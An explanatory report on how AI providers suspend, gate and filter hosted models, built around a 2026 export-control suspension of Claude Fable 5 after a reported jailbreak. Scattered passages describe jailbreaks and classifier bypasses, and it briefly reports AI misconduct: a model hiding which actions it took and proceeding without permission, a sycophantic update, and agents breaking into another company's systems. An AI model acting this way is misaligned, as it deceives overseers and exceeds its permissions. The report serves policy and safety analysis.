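# How AI providers decide to withdraw or restrict models, and what it does to their customers

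## What AI providers can switch off and why they do

On June 9, 2026, the American company Anthropic put a new AI model, Claude Fable 5, on sale. Three days later it switched the model off for every customer. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) attributes the shutdown to a government order to deny access to foreign nationals. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced the end of the order on June 30, and Anthropic restored service the next day.

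Most people use large AI models as hosted services. Customers send requests over the internet to a model running in a data centre, and whoever runs the service can restrict or stop it at any time, even after businesses have built products on it. A provider is a company that develops a model and offers it to others. A downstream customer is any person or organisation that uses the model, whether directly, through a cloud service or inside another company's product. Understanding a withdrawal requires knowing who in that chain blocked the model, what kind of block it was, and whether the provider wanted it.

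### How a hosted model reaches its users

A provider's hosted model often reaches end users through a cloud service that sells access and an application maker that builds the model into a product. End users can also go straight to the provider (*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, 2025). *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) treats these links as a network, in which one organisation is upstream of another if it supplies something that materially enables the other's AI work. The map draws on more than 13,000 public documents and includes about 9,700 organisations, though it misses private deals and is densest around the large model providers. A decision upstream can affect everyone downstream, including people who have no contract with the provider.

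Fable 5 was available through all of these routes. Anthropic sold it through its own website and developer platform, and so did three cloud companies: Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud and Microsoft. AWS (2026) describes two ways to use it there. Amazon Bedrock keeps customers' data within AWS's infrastructure, while Anthropic operates Claude Platform on AWS and Amazon handles the billing. GitHub also offered Fable 5 in Copilot, its coding assistant (GitHub, 2026).

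The model can be blocked at each link between Anthropic and the end user. Anthropic can stop serving it or put a filter in front of it. The cloud company can revoke access. On June 12, AWS said Anthropic had asked it to do so for all users in all regions, according to Reuters' *BRIEF-AWS- Anthropic Has Asked Us To Revoke Access To Claude Fable 5*. The application maker can remove the model from its product, as GitHub did the same day across all versions of Copilot. The customer's own administrators can also control access. GitHub left Fable 5 off by default on its business plans, and an administrator who turned it on had to accept that Anthropic would keep prompts and outputs for up to 30 days. The end user can only pick another model, if the product offers one.

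Neumann and Singh (2026) point out in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* that each of these parties generally sees and controls only the components it manages. So a programmer who finds a model missing from a menu may be unable to tell whether the provider, the cloud company, the application maker or their own employer removed it.

A provider can also restrict a model without taking it away. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, divide a hosted system into three layers:

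- The model layer is the trained model itself.
- The system layer surrounds it: standing instructions to the model, safety filters, access to tools, and the routing that decides which model answers a request.
- The surface layer is what the user meets, such as a chatbot or a programming interface, and it includes swapping one model for another in mid-conversation.

A provider can change what customers can do by tightening a filter, even though the model and its name stay the same. Abraham and Bucknall call this a silent update if the provider tells nobody. None of the nine providers they examined published enough for an outsider to confirm that the model on offer is the one described in its safety documents. Any list of restrictions compiled from public announcements is therefore probably incomplete.

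### Why nobody can recall open weights

Switching off or restricting a model requires control of the machine that runs it. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training, and its maker cannot switch off the downloaded copies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats such releases as irreversible because people can run, modify and share the copies on their own computers.

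*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. When OpenAI found that an update to its hosted model GPT-4o behaved badly, it went back to an earlier version. It could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that had more than 3 million downloads a month from one website. A company can make an open-weight model harder to get by no longer distributing it, but it cannot reliably stop people using and sharing existing copies. Filters released with the weights don't help much either, because whoever runs the model can turn them off.

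Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that the host of a closed model can roll out a fix to everyone, whereas a fix to an open-weight model works only if downstream developers adopt it. They conclude that developers need to set more cautious limits before an open release, because they won't have those controls afterward. This lack of control partly protects customers, because no provider can take back a copy they already hold. However, a customer who rents an open-weight model from a hosting company can still lose that service.

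### Jailbreaks, filters and the ways of withdrawing a model

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. In the case behind the June order, researchers at Amazon used prompts that got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one instance, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. A narrow jailbreak unblocks one behaviour, while a universal jailbreak unblocks a whole class of behaviours with a single technique.

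One of the main defences is the safety classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and outputs and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. If someone asks Fable 5 to build a chain of software exploits, the classifier should stop the request. Anthropic also sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. It calls this band of probably harmless requests the safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. As a result, the classifiers produce false positives, such as blocking a programmer's innocent question. After the June episode, Anthropic arranged for an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, to serve as a fallback model, which takes over requests that Fable 5's classifiers block.

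Stronger steps change who can use a model, or whether anyone can.

- Gating limits a capability to some users, places or purposes while keeping it in service. Claude Mythos 5 has the same underlying model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, and Anthropic released it only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Giving vetted users what the public cannot have is known as trusted access. Google took a similar course in September 2026, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026), when it kept its Gemini 4 Argon model to a limited group.
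- Suspension switches off a released model or feature, with the possibility of its return. Fable 5 between June 12 and July 1 is an example.
- Rollback replaces a model version with an earlier one. OpenAI finished releasing its GPT-4o update on April 25, 2025 and began reversing it on April 28. As OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) recounts, the company first changed the model's standing instructions, late on a Sunday night, to reduce the harm quickly. The full rollback then took about 24 hours.
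- Retirement is the planned and permanent end of a model's service. Anthropic told developers on September 30, 2026 that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5, and did so on November 30. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models. The dates hold only on platforms that Anthropic operates. Amazon Bedrock and the version of the service that Google manages set their own, so the same model can end on different days for different customers.

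For customers, the practical difference between a retirement and a suspension is often how much notice they get. Retirement gives them about two months to test a replacement. Anthropic received the June order at 5:21 p.m. and announced the suspension that day.

### What sets a restriction off

Providers sometimes withdraw or restrict a model because people get it to do something harmful, with or without a jailbreak. In January 2026 people used Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, to sexualise images of women and children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced three million such images within days, according to *Rogue agents, shelved models and calls to slow down* (2026).

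A model can also cause harm without an attacker. The GPT-4o update was sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. OpenAI found that it validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. More recently, OpenAI cancelled the planned October 2026 release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had become worse in two respects, according to *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026), which cites the *Wall Street Journal*. The model was not always honest about which actions it had taken, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission. Providers have withdrawn models over faults of this kind for years. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within 16 hours because of toxic output, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica within three days because it made things up. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee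 and Williams, 2023), an early study of how developers can restrict models after release, includes both cases.

Governments can also restrict models, using quite different legal means. Malaysia and Indonesia temporarily banned Grok. *How states could effectively ban ChatGPT* (Scribner, 2026) explains, in connection with Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, that US states can already limit who uses an AI product, what it does and where it operates. The US Commerce Department based its order against Fable 5 on export controls, which limit foreigners' access to sensitive technology. The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the order as the first known American use of those powers for such a purpose.

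The triggers can overlap. Governments banned Grok after users misused it, and the Commerce Department issued an order after Amazon's researchers found a jailbreak. The June suspension began with that jailbreak, but the jailbreak may not be why the model was taken offline.

### Finding, posture and compulsion

Any restriction has three possible explanations. The problem found may have been so severe that almost any provider would have acted, the provider may accept less risk than its competitors, or an authority may have required it to act.

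The middle explanation is what customers call vendor risk posture, meaning how much risk of misuse, harm or legal trouble a provider accepts, as shown by its written rules, safeguards and past decisions. O'Brien and colleagues similarly suggest that a company's risk tolerance might determine its threshold for a shutdown. In June, Anthropic used the word "posture" to describe a position it said it had set out at launch. Under that position, no safeguard is perfect, so the company aims to keep jailbreaks narrow or expensive and to catch attacks through monitoring.

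A provider's posture can lead to a restriction even without an incident or an order. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and that no incident had caused the delay. *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model Training as Sabotage Allegations Swirl* (Wright, 2026) reports that critics wondered whether the company's safeguards also protect its competitive interests. Posture is hard to judge from a provider's own statements because caution and commercial advantage can be reasons for the same step.

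GPT-6.1 Astra is a mixed case because there was a finding but apparently no order. OpenAI held the model back because it "didn't quite meet the bar", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. OpenAI set that bar itself, and this case alone doesn't show whether another company would have released a model with the same faults.

Comparing responses to similar findings gives better evidence. If two models show the same weakness and only one is withdrawn, severity cannot be the whole explanation. The June suspension allows such a comparison. Anthropic tested other models on the tasks in Amazon's report and found that several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. But GitHub kept offering Haiku 4.5 on the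 day it suspended Fable 5.

Anthropic ran those tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result. A government could also argue that the same breach is more serious in a stronger model. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, which Anthropic says surpasses all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, so a small hole in the safeguards might lead to a larger one. It is unclear whether officials reasoned this way, because Anthropic says their letter gave no specific details of the concern.

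A recorded objection is useful too, particularly if the provider makes it while complying. On June 12, Anthropic wrote that it disagreed that a narrow potential jailbreak should lead to the recall of a commercial model. This is fairly strong evidence that it would not have suspended Fable 5 voluntarily. Objecting also helps to placate angry customers, so the evidence would be weaker if Anthropic had said nothing beforehand about tolerating narrow jailbreaks. Silence proves less, because a provider that says nothing might agree with the order or might not want to quarrel with a regulator.

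A provider can restrict access more broadly than an order requires. The June directive covered foreign nationals, but Anthropic cut off everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

It is harder to tell why a provider does nothing. O'Brien and colleagues list the ways a shutdown can hurt a company: lost revenue, a damaged reputation, legal claims from customers whose products break, and an advantage for less careful competitors. They worried in 2023 that companies would become less willing to withdraw models as more products came to depend on them. Tay and Galactica were easy to withdraw partly because hardly anyone had built on them. A provider that leaves a widely used model running after a bad report may think the finding is minor or the outage would be too expensive.

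## Setting limits before a model is released

Providers make many of their decisions about restricting a model before releasing it. They write down which abilities would be dangerous, test the model for them and decide which to withhold. These decisions also determine what later counts as a jailbreak, because users can only get around limits that the provider has set.

### Thresholds and the duties that come with them

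Developers of the most advanced models publish frontier safety policies, which explain how they plan to handle severe risks. Most of these policies set capability thresholds, which describe what a model would have to be able to do before it needs stronger safeguards. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, compared twelve of the policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It found capability thresholds in nine, conditions for halting a release in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight.

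Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, as quoted by METR, defines them as levels at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without countermeasures. To set one, the company identifies the main ways a model could lead to severe harm and the minimum abilities it would need. The framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation, machine-learning research and misalignment (models acting against their developers' intentions). A model reaches one of the weapons levels if the help it gives people with low to medium resources adds expected harm "at severe scale". The company has to estimate this because no single test score is enough to determine it.

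OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of model capability. A model with High capability could increase the risk of severe harm through existing routes, so OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before deploying it. A model with Critical capability could create new routes to severe harm, so OpenAI must also have safeguards during development.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two ways a model can meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The first is to find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and write working exploits for them, without human help. The second is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal.

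Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 8, sets four thresholds. Two cover AI that could help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, and AI that could replace the rare experts needed to design new kinds. Another covers AI with enough access and independence to carry out serious sabotage. The last covers AI that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up.

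For each threshold, Anthropic lists its own plans separately from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For known weapons, it promises to keep its safety classifiers at least as robust as its earlier ones, control access, and reward people who report jailbreaks. It expects these measures to meet the standard it sets out for the industry. For automated AI research, it promises several security and monitoring projects but says it cannot guarantee on its own how safe such advanced AI will be. Its commitment is therefore weakest at the threshold where it expects all the other dangers to develop fastest.

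Earlier versions of the policy committed Anthropic to reducing its own models' risks to acceptable levels, whatever its competitors did. The company dropped that approach in February 2026, arguing that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The worry is reasonable, but the change makes Anthropic's actions harder to predict from the policy, because some of its commitments now depend on how it judges its rivals.

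An appendix to Anthropic's policy says that if the company has clear evidence that it is well ahead of everyone else with a highly capable model, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make such an argument, it will match or exceed their caution, and delay if necessary. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. OpenAI has likewise said that it may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system.

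### What the thresholds leave to judgement

OpenAI first applied its Critical threshold in the summer of 2026, to the model it later released as GPT-6 Astra. On August 7, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out Critical capability. On September 1, it concluded that the model had crossed the threshold.

Astra scored 100% on a benchmark for turning known flaws into exploits. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 recent ones, and Astra found and exploited two previously unknown flaws during that test. In expert-led trials, it broke out of a well-defended browser and took full control of a well-defended operating system. The definition requires "many" such systems, so OpenAI had to decide whether the evidence was enough. It took the more cautious reading, which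 meant more work and delay for the company.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, points out that the framework did not yet specify how to respond when a model crossed the line into Critical capability. OpenAI worked out many of the responses while it was already developing Astra. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in part of the training, tighter isolation of models from the internet, and monitoring that used roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it watched. OpenAI also promised to revise the framework.

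But the threshold does not fully explain that pause. During a recent cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents had broken into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI says it stopped some training after this incident to strengthen its research environment. It's hard to say how long it would have paused for the threshold or the incident alone.

Company leaders make the final decision at both OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the advice of its Safety Advisory Group. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is good enough and what to release. They need explicit approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, if the case for going ahead relies heavily on competitors' models being just as risky. Anthropic also publishes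 a risk report every three to six months. Outside reviewers examine some of these reports and can criticise a decision in public, but the policy gives them no power to block it.

The law now limits this discretion somewhat by requiring companies to set thresholds, though they still have a lot of say over where to set them. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework with thresholds for catastrophic risk and to comply with it, as METR notes. The European Union's Code of Practice asks its signatories for measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices fit these rules.

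A provider can also restrict a model that has crossed no threshold. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks that appropriate. Its most visible safeguards on Fable 5 were against cyberattacks, but its current policy has no threshold for them, and nothing in its changelog suggests that the version in force at Fable 5's launch had one either. The policy covers only catastrophic risks, and Anthropic handles other dangers through its usage rules and product safeguards. A customer who had read only the policy could not have predicted which requests Fable 5 would refuse.

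### Giving the capability only to vetted users

A provider that has decided an ability is dangerous can control who uses it, block individual requests, or try to keep the model from learning it. *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, a report series from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls these three classes of safeguard access control, detection and intervention, and capability limitation.

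In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, citing a leap in hacking ability. It gave them access so that they could secure their software under a programme called Project Glasswing, whose partners include Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used Mythos to find and patch 271 vulnerabilities in one release, according to Claw Times.

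The best argument for trusted access is that it lets defenders fix flaws before attackers get a tool that finds them. But the Mozilla figure does not show how many of those flaws a weaker model would have missed. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. That supports restricting exploit writing more than keeping bug-finding from the many defenders outside the programme.

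OpenAI offered more levels of access. Its Daybreak programme, which began in May 2026, gave vetted users a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer restrictions. A specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, was for a smaller group. Claw Times reported that OpenAI gave EU institutions a preview of this model, while Anthropic had not given them one of Mythos. By June the full model was in limited release, according to TestingCatalog.

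OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes the two tiers that followed in August. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders OpenAI's general models without the usual cybersecurity filters. Daybreak Red gives them specialised models for work such as writing exploits to test a system. Applicants must prove their identity, accept monitoring and sign legal statements about how they will use the models. Since September 1, individual members have also needed a hardware security key, a physical device for logging in, which makes it harder for an attacker to get in with a stolen password.

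Passing these checks does not guarantee that the model will help. OpenAI measured how often its models completed advanced security requests, such as getting around a login system or chaining several exploits together:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

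Removing the filters from GPT-5.6 Sol made almost no difference to these requests, because the model had been trained to refuse them. Security researchers complained that GPT-5.5-Cyber also kept refusing, and OpenAI trained its successor to refuse less. So vetting works fully only if the provider also builds a model that will do the work. Such a model is valuable to both attackers and defenders. In the core of one popular operating system, GPT-5.6-Cyber found more than 400 flaws that could give an intruder greater control.

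The main objection to trusted access is that it leaves out defenders who may need it. A large company can show that it is trustworthy more easily than a volunteer who maintains a small piece of widely used software can. OpenAI tries to reach more organisations through security firms such as Accenture, IBM and CrowdStrike. According to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026), these partners use the models on their customers' behalf, and the customers get no direct access. This may help an organisation without its own security team more than direct access would, but the organisation still has to hire a partner. OpenAI acknowledges that too many defenders lack access.

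OpenAI argued in June that defensive capabilities should not be concentrated in the hands of a few. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (Shao, 2026) reports that five months later the company released GPT-6 Cyber, initially to a small number of approved customers, because of concerns that malicious users could use it to make attacks much more powerful. These positions are compatible if access widens quickly. Until it does, defenders without access face the same threats with weaker tools.

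### Blocking requests with a classifier

Gating Mythos Preview kept ordinary customers from using the model, even for work unrelated to security. With Fable 5, Anthropic tried to release a model of the same class to everyone and block only its dangerous cyber uses. Anthropic says it doubled the number of people working on the safeguards in the month before launch by moving staff from other teams.

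After restoring the model in July, Anthropic published a detailed list of what its classifiers should block. It sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block all |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development, finding flaws that other widely available models can't | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to trusted people |
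| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Debugging, applying patches, analysing existing malware | Allow, with some accidental blocks |

A dual-use ability can help both attackers and defenders. Anthropic acknowledges that every security skill is dual-use to some degree, and that defenders regularly use some of the techniques it prohibits. It prohibits those techniques because they help attackers much more than defenders.

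The classifier shuts out the most professionals when it blocks high-risk dual use. In a penetration test, for example, a company pays someone to break into its systems and report the weak points. A criminal may type the same request as the tester, and a classifier that has only the conversation can't reliably tell who is asking or whether they have permission. Anthropic therefore blocks both, and describes this as a stopgap until it can check who people are. Trusted access complements the classifier because it can restore blocked uses to people who pass vetting.

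The boundary also depends on other companies. Anthropic tries to stop Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models cannot. If a competitor releases a model that can find them, the same request moves from high risk to low risk even though Fable 5 has not changed. This is reasonable because blocking a widely available ability hinders defenders and barely slows attackers. But it also lets the least cautious competitor influence what everyone else allows.

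A provider can adjust classifiers after launch without retraining the main model, and customers keep access to everything the classifiers do not block. Classifiers can also factor in an account's history. OpenAI says it has Astra refuse a broader range of requests from accounts the company considers higher risk.

However, people can trick classifiers, and the safety margin means that some harmless requests are flagged too. Anthropic knew before launch that a larger margin would frustrate people, and accepted this so that it could offer the model's other abilities widely. The classifier it added after the June order flags harmless coding requests even more often. OpenAI similarly warned that Astra's safeguards would at first cause more friction than it ultimately wanted, and could interrupt work that did not appear to involve security.

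### What a stricter setting costs

An example with invented numbers shows why false positives can add up quickly. Suppose a model receives 10 million requests a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. On a looser setting, the classifier catches 95% of the harmful requests and blocks 0.1% of the benign ones. On a stricter setting, it catches 99% and blocks 1%.

| Per day | Looser | Stricter | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
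| Harmful requests stopped | 950 | 990 | +40 |
| Harmful requests missed | 50 | 10 | −40 |
| Benign requests blocked | 9,999 | 99,990 | +89,991 |
| Share of blocked requests that are harmful | 8.7% | 1.0% | −7.7 points |

The stricter setting stops 40 more harmful requests and blocks about 90,000 more benign ones, or roughly 2,250 for each additional harmful request stopped. The ratio is high because only 1,000 of the daily requests are harmful, while even a small error rate blocks many of the nearly 10 million benign ones. If 10,000 of the daily requests were harmful, the ratio would fall to about 225.

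Whether 2,250 false positives are too many for each extra harmful request stopped depends on what that request would do. If each false positive wastes a dollar's worth of someone's time, the stricter setting costs $2,250 per extra request stopped. That would be a low price for blocking help with an attack on a hospital, but a high one for blocking a crude scam that the sender could have written without help. The cost falls if the provider passes blocked requests to a capable fallback model, because many users will still get an answer.

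The case for the stricter setting is stronger when attackers can try repeatedly. If an attacker tries 20 times and each attempt has the same independent chance of getting through, at least one succeeds 64% of the time with the looser setting (5% per attempt) and 18% of the time with the stricter one (1% per attempt). Real attempts are not independent, since attackers learn from failures and providers ban accounts, but repeated attempts can still make a difference of four percentage points matter more than it seems to.

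The averages also don't show which users are blocked most often. A novelist will rarely trigger a cybersecurity filter. If all the false positives fell on 500,000 benign requests about code and security, the stricter setting would block one in five of them, although the overall rate would still be 1%. Two providers with different postures could agree on all these numbers and still choose different settings, because they disagree about how much inconvenience a prevented attack is worth.

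### Leaving the skill out of training

Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro worse at hacking before releasing it on October 23, 2026, by removing cyberattack material from its training. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026).

Removing material from training is attractive because the limit remains in copies of the model, which mattered once Moonshot made the weights public on November 4. Anyone running a copy can turn off a filter, but doing so doesn't give the model knowledge it never acquired. This approach also requires no user monitoring or identity checks.

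The reduction was modest, though. The previous model had scored 33%, and without the removal the new one would have scored 57.5 points higher. The removal cut that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth, so Moonshot still released a model much better at hacking than its predecessor. One likely reason the reduction was small is that hacking draws on general programming skill, which Moonshot had every reason to keep. The total score also does not show whether the model lost the abilities attackers would value most or ones that hardly matter.

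This choice is hard to tie to a written rule. Moonshot was not among the twelve developers whose policies METR compared in December 2025. The decision suggests that a company can give up some performance for safety even when it is about to lose control of the model. But a company that wanted to keep dangerous hacking skills from the public entirely would have had to reduce the model's abilities much further or keep the weights private.

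Removing a model's skill at writing attacks also hurts defenders, because the same knowledge helps people recognise attacks. A provider that blocks requests can exempt a trusted hospital or security firm, but one that has removed the skill would have to train another version for them. For a hosted model, that makes removal a poor substitute for filters and vetting. With an open-weight model, people can do the extra training themselves, so a volunteer whom no provider would have vetted could restore some of the missing skill to protect their software. An attacker could also restore it.

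## Judging how serious a reported jailbreak is

People will get around some of a provider's limits, however carefully it sets them. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* cites a proof, published in June 2026 by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt.

Skilled testers can also work fast. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours. The institute jailbroke Fable 5 within hours in single exchanges and within days in multi-step work. If providers withdrew a model after every such jailbreak, no advanced model would stay on sale for long. Providers, and governments that hear about these reports, therefore have to work out which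 ones are serious.

### Who can report a jailbreak, and on what terms

An outsider who finds a jailbreak may have nowhere to send it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only developers of advanced models with concrete routes for reporting one. Other large developers, including Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. These were the options in early August 2026:

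| Provider | Route | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Programme on HackerOne, a site for reporting security flaws, open to anyone | No payment and no non-disclosure agreement. Researchers can publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and can tell other affected providers |
| Anthropic, for biological weapons | Bounty programme, by application | Up to $35,000. A non-disclosure agreement covers even jailbreaks that Anthropic has fixed |
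| OpenAI, for biological and similar weapons | Bounty programme, by application | A non-disclosure agreement covers prompts, outputs, findings and communications |
| Google | Feedback buttons and a legal form inside the product | No place to describe the method and no promise of action |
| SpaceXAI | An email address | No stated process |
| Meta | None for jailbreaks | None |

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* describes the biology scheme, in which participants get free access to a copy of the latest model with its classifiers running and try to make it answer a set of harmful biology questions. Anthropic pays only for new universal jailbreaks, and pays more the more detailed and accurate the answers are. It grades them with an internal rubric at its "sole criteria and discretion".

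Some secrecy is reasonable, because publishing a working jailbreak before the provider fixes it gives it to attackers. The case for secrecy is weaker once a fix is in place, although an old technique can still help someone devise a new one. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the agreements protect companies' reputations more than they protect the public. They prefer the older custom in software security, where researchers kept a flaw secret for a few months and then published it.

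They also suspect that Anthropic opened its cyber channel because of outside pressure after the June suspension. The timing fits, since Anthropic announced the programme as it restored the model. But the subject may also explain the decision, because publicity about a software flaw helps defenders patch it, while a weapon recipe can't be patched.

Google says it has no such programme because fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. They also suggest that companies may worry about liability, because a record of known risks could help someone suing them prove negligence. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak that had produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. This single case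 doesn't show how the company handles reports in general.

Both authors have a stake in this. Barton-Cooper has submitted jailbreaks himself, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) measured what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak four models reliably. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted the attacks. In this small test, the models with weaker safeguards came from companies without a proper reporting channel. Outside that test, however, another universal jailbreak did get GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

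Amazon didn't need these channels because it is one of Anthropic's largest investors, sells its models and belongs to Project Glasswing. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic what its researchers had found. Then, on June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to take it to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so that day. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber abilities of all the most advanced models, including those from other companies. The government heard about the finding before officials and Anthropic had agreed on what it meant.

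### What Amazon's researchers got from Fable 5

A provider that receives a jailbreak report first has to repeat the technique, check that the output works, and find out whether the technique succeeds on other tasks. Then it has to compare the result with what people can already do without the jailbreak.

Katie Moussouris, a security expert who created Microsoft's first bug bounty programme, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, which she wrote for Luta Security, the company she runs, she says the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. After several manual steps, they ended up with scripts for testing whether patches worked. Moussouris considered this ordinary defensive work and denied that it was a bypass.

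Anthropic's account of the same results also includes the code showing how to exploit a flaw. Both descriptions could be accurate, since one way to test a patch is to try the attack it should stop. But the difference affects the rating, because Anthropic wants Fable 5 to help people repair software and also wants to block the automatic writing of exploits. This makes it hard to classify a script that tests a patch by exploiting the flaw.

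Anthropic classified the reported jailbreak as minor, meaning that it mostly gets into the safety margin and doesn't reach the core harmful behaviour. Anthropic ranks minor jailbreaks below narrow but harmful ones and well below universal ones. Its June 12 statement, which the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog, described the vulnerabilities as minor, relatively simple and already known.

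Anthropic's strongest evidence is its comparison with weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 all matched Fable 5 on both the vulnerabilities and the exploit demonstration, so an attacker who wanted these particular results did not need to jailbreak Fable 5.

However, this is better evidence about the output than about the technique. The flaws in the test were either already public or planted by the researchers, and the public ones may have been in the models' training data. Fable 5 is supposed to outperform weaker models on flaws that are hard to find. Someone would have to try the technique on code whose flaws the weaker models can't find to learn whether it unlocked that ability. Anthropic says the technique exposed no unique Mythos-level abilities, but the comparison it published covers only the flaws in Amazon's report.

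### Why officials saw a greater danger

Officials rejected Anthropic's argument about other models. Herrera and Nolan report that the officials maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that a "highly credible" partner trusted by both sides had found the jailbreak, and that Anthropic's chief executive had refused to fix it or withdraw the model (Fortune, 2026).

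According to Tom's Hardware, Sacks described the guardrails as the ones separating the consumer model from the unrestricted one. On that view, the barrier between the public and Mythos 5 mattered more than the handful of simple flaws in the report.

Officials also objected to Anthropic's attitude. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the company had at first treated the finding as "not a real issue" (*They screwed us*, 2026). A source close to Anthropic denied that it had refused to resolve the problem. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official complained that Anthropic had not taken the request to fix the problem seriously enough. A provider that rates a jailbreak correctly can still alarm a government and damage its trust by dismissing the problem too quickly.

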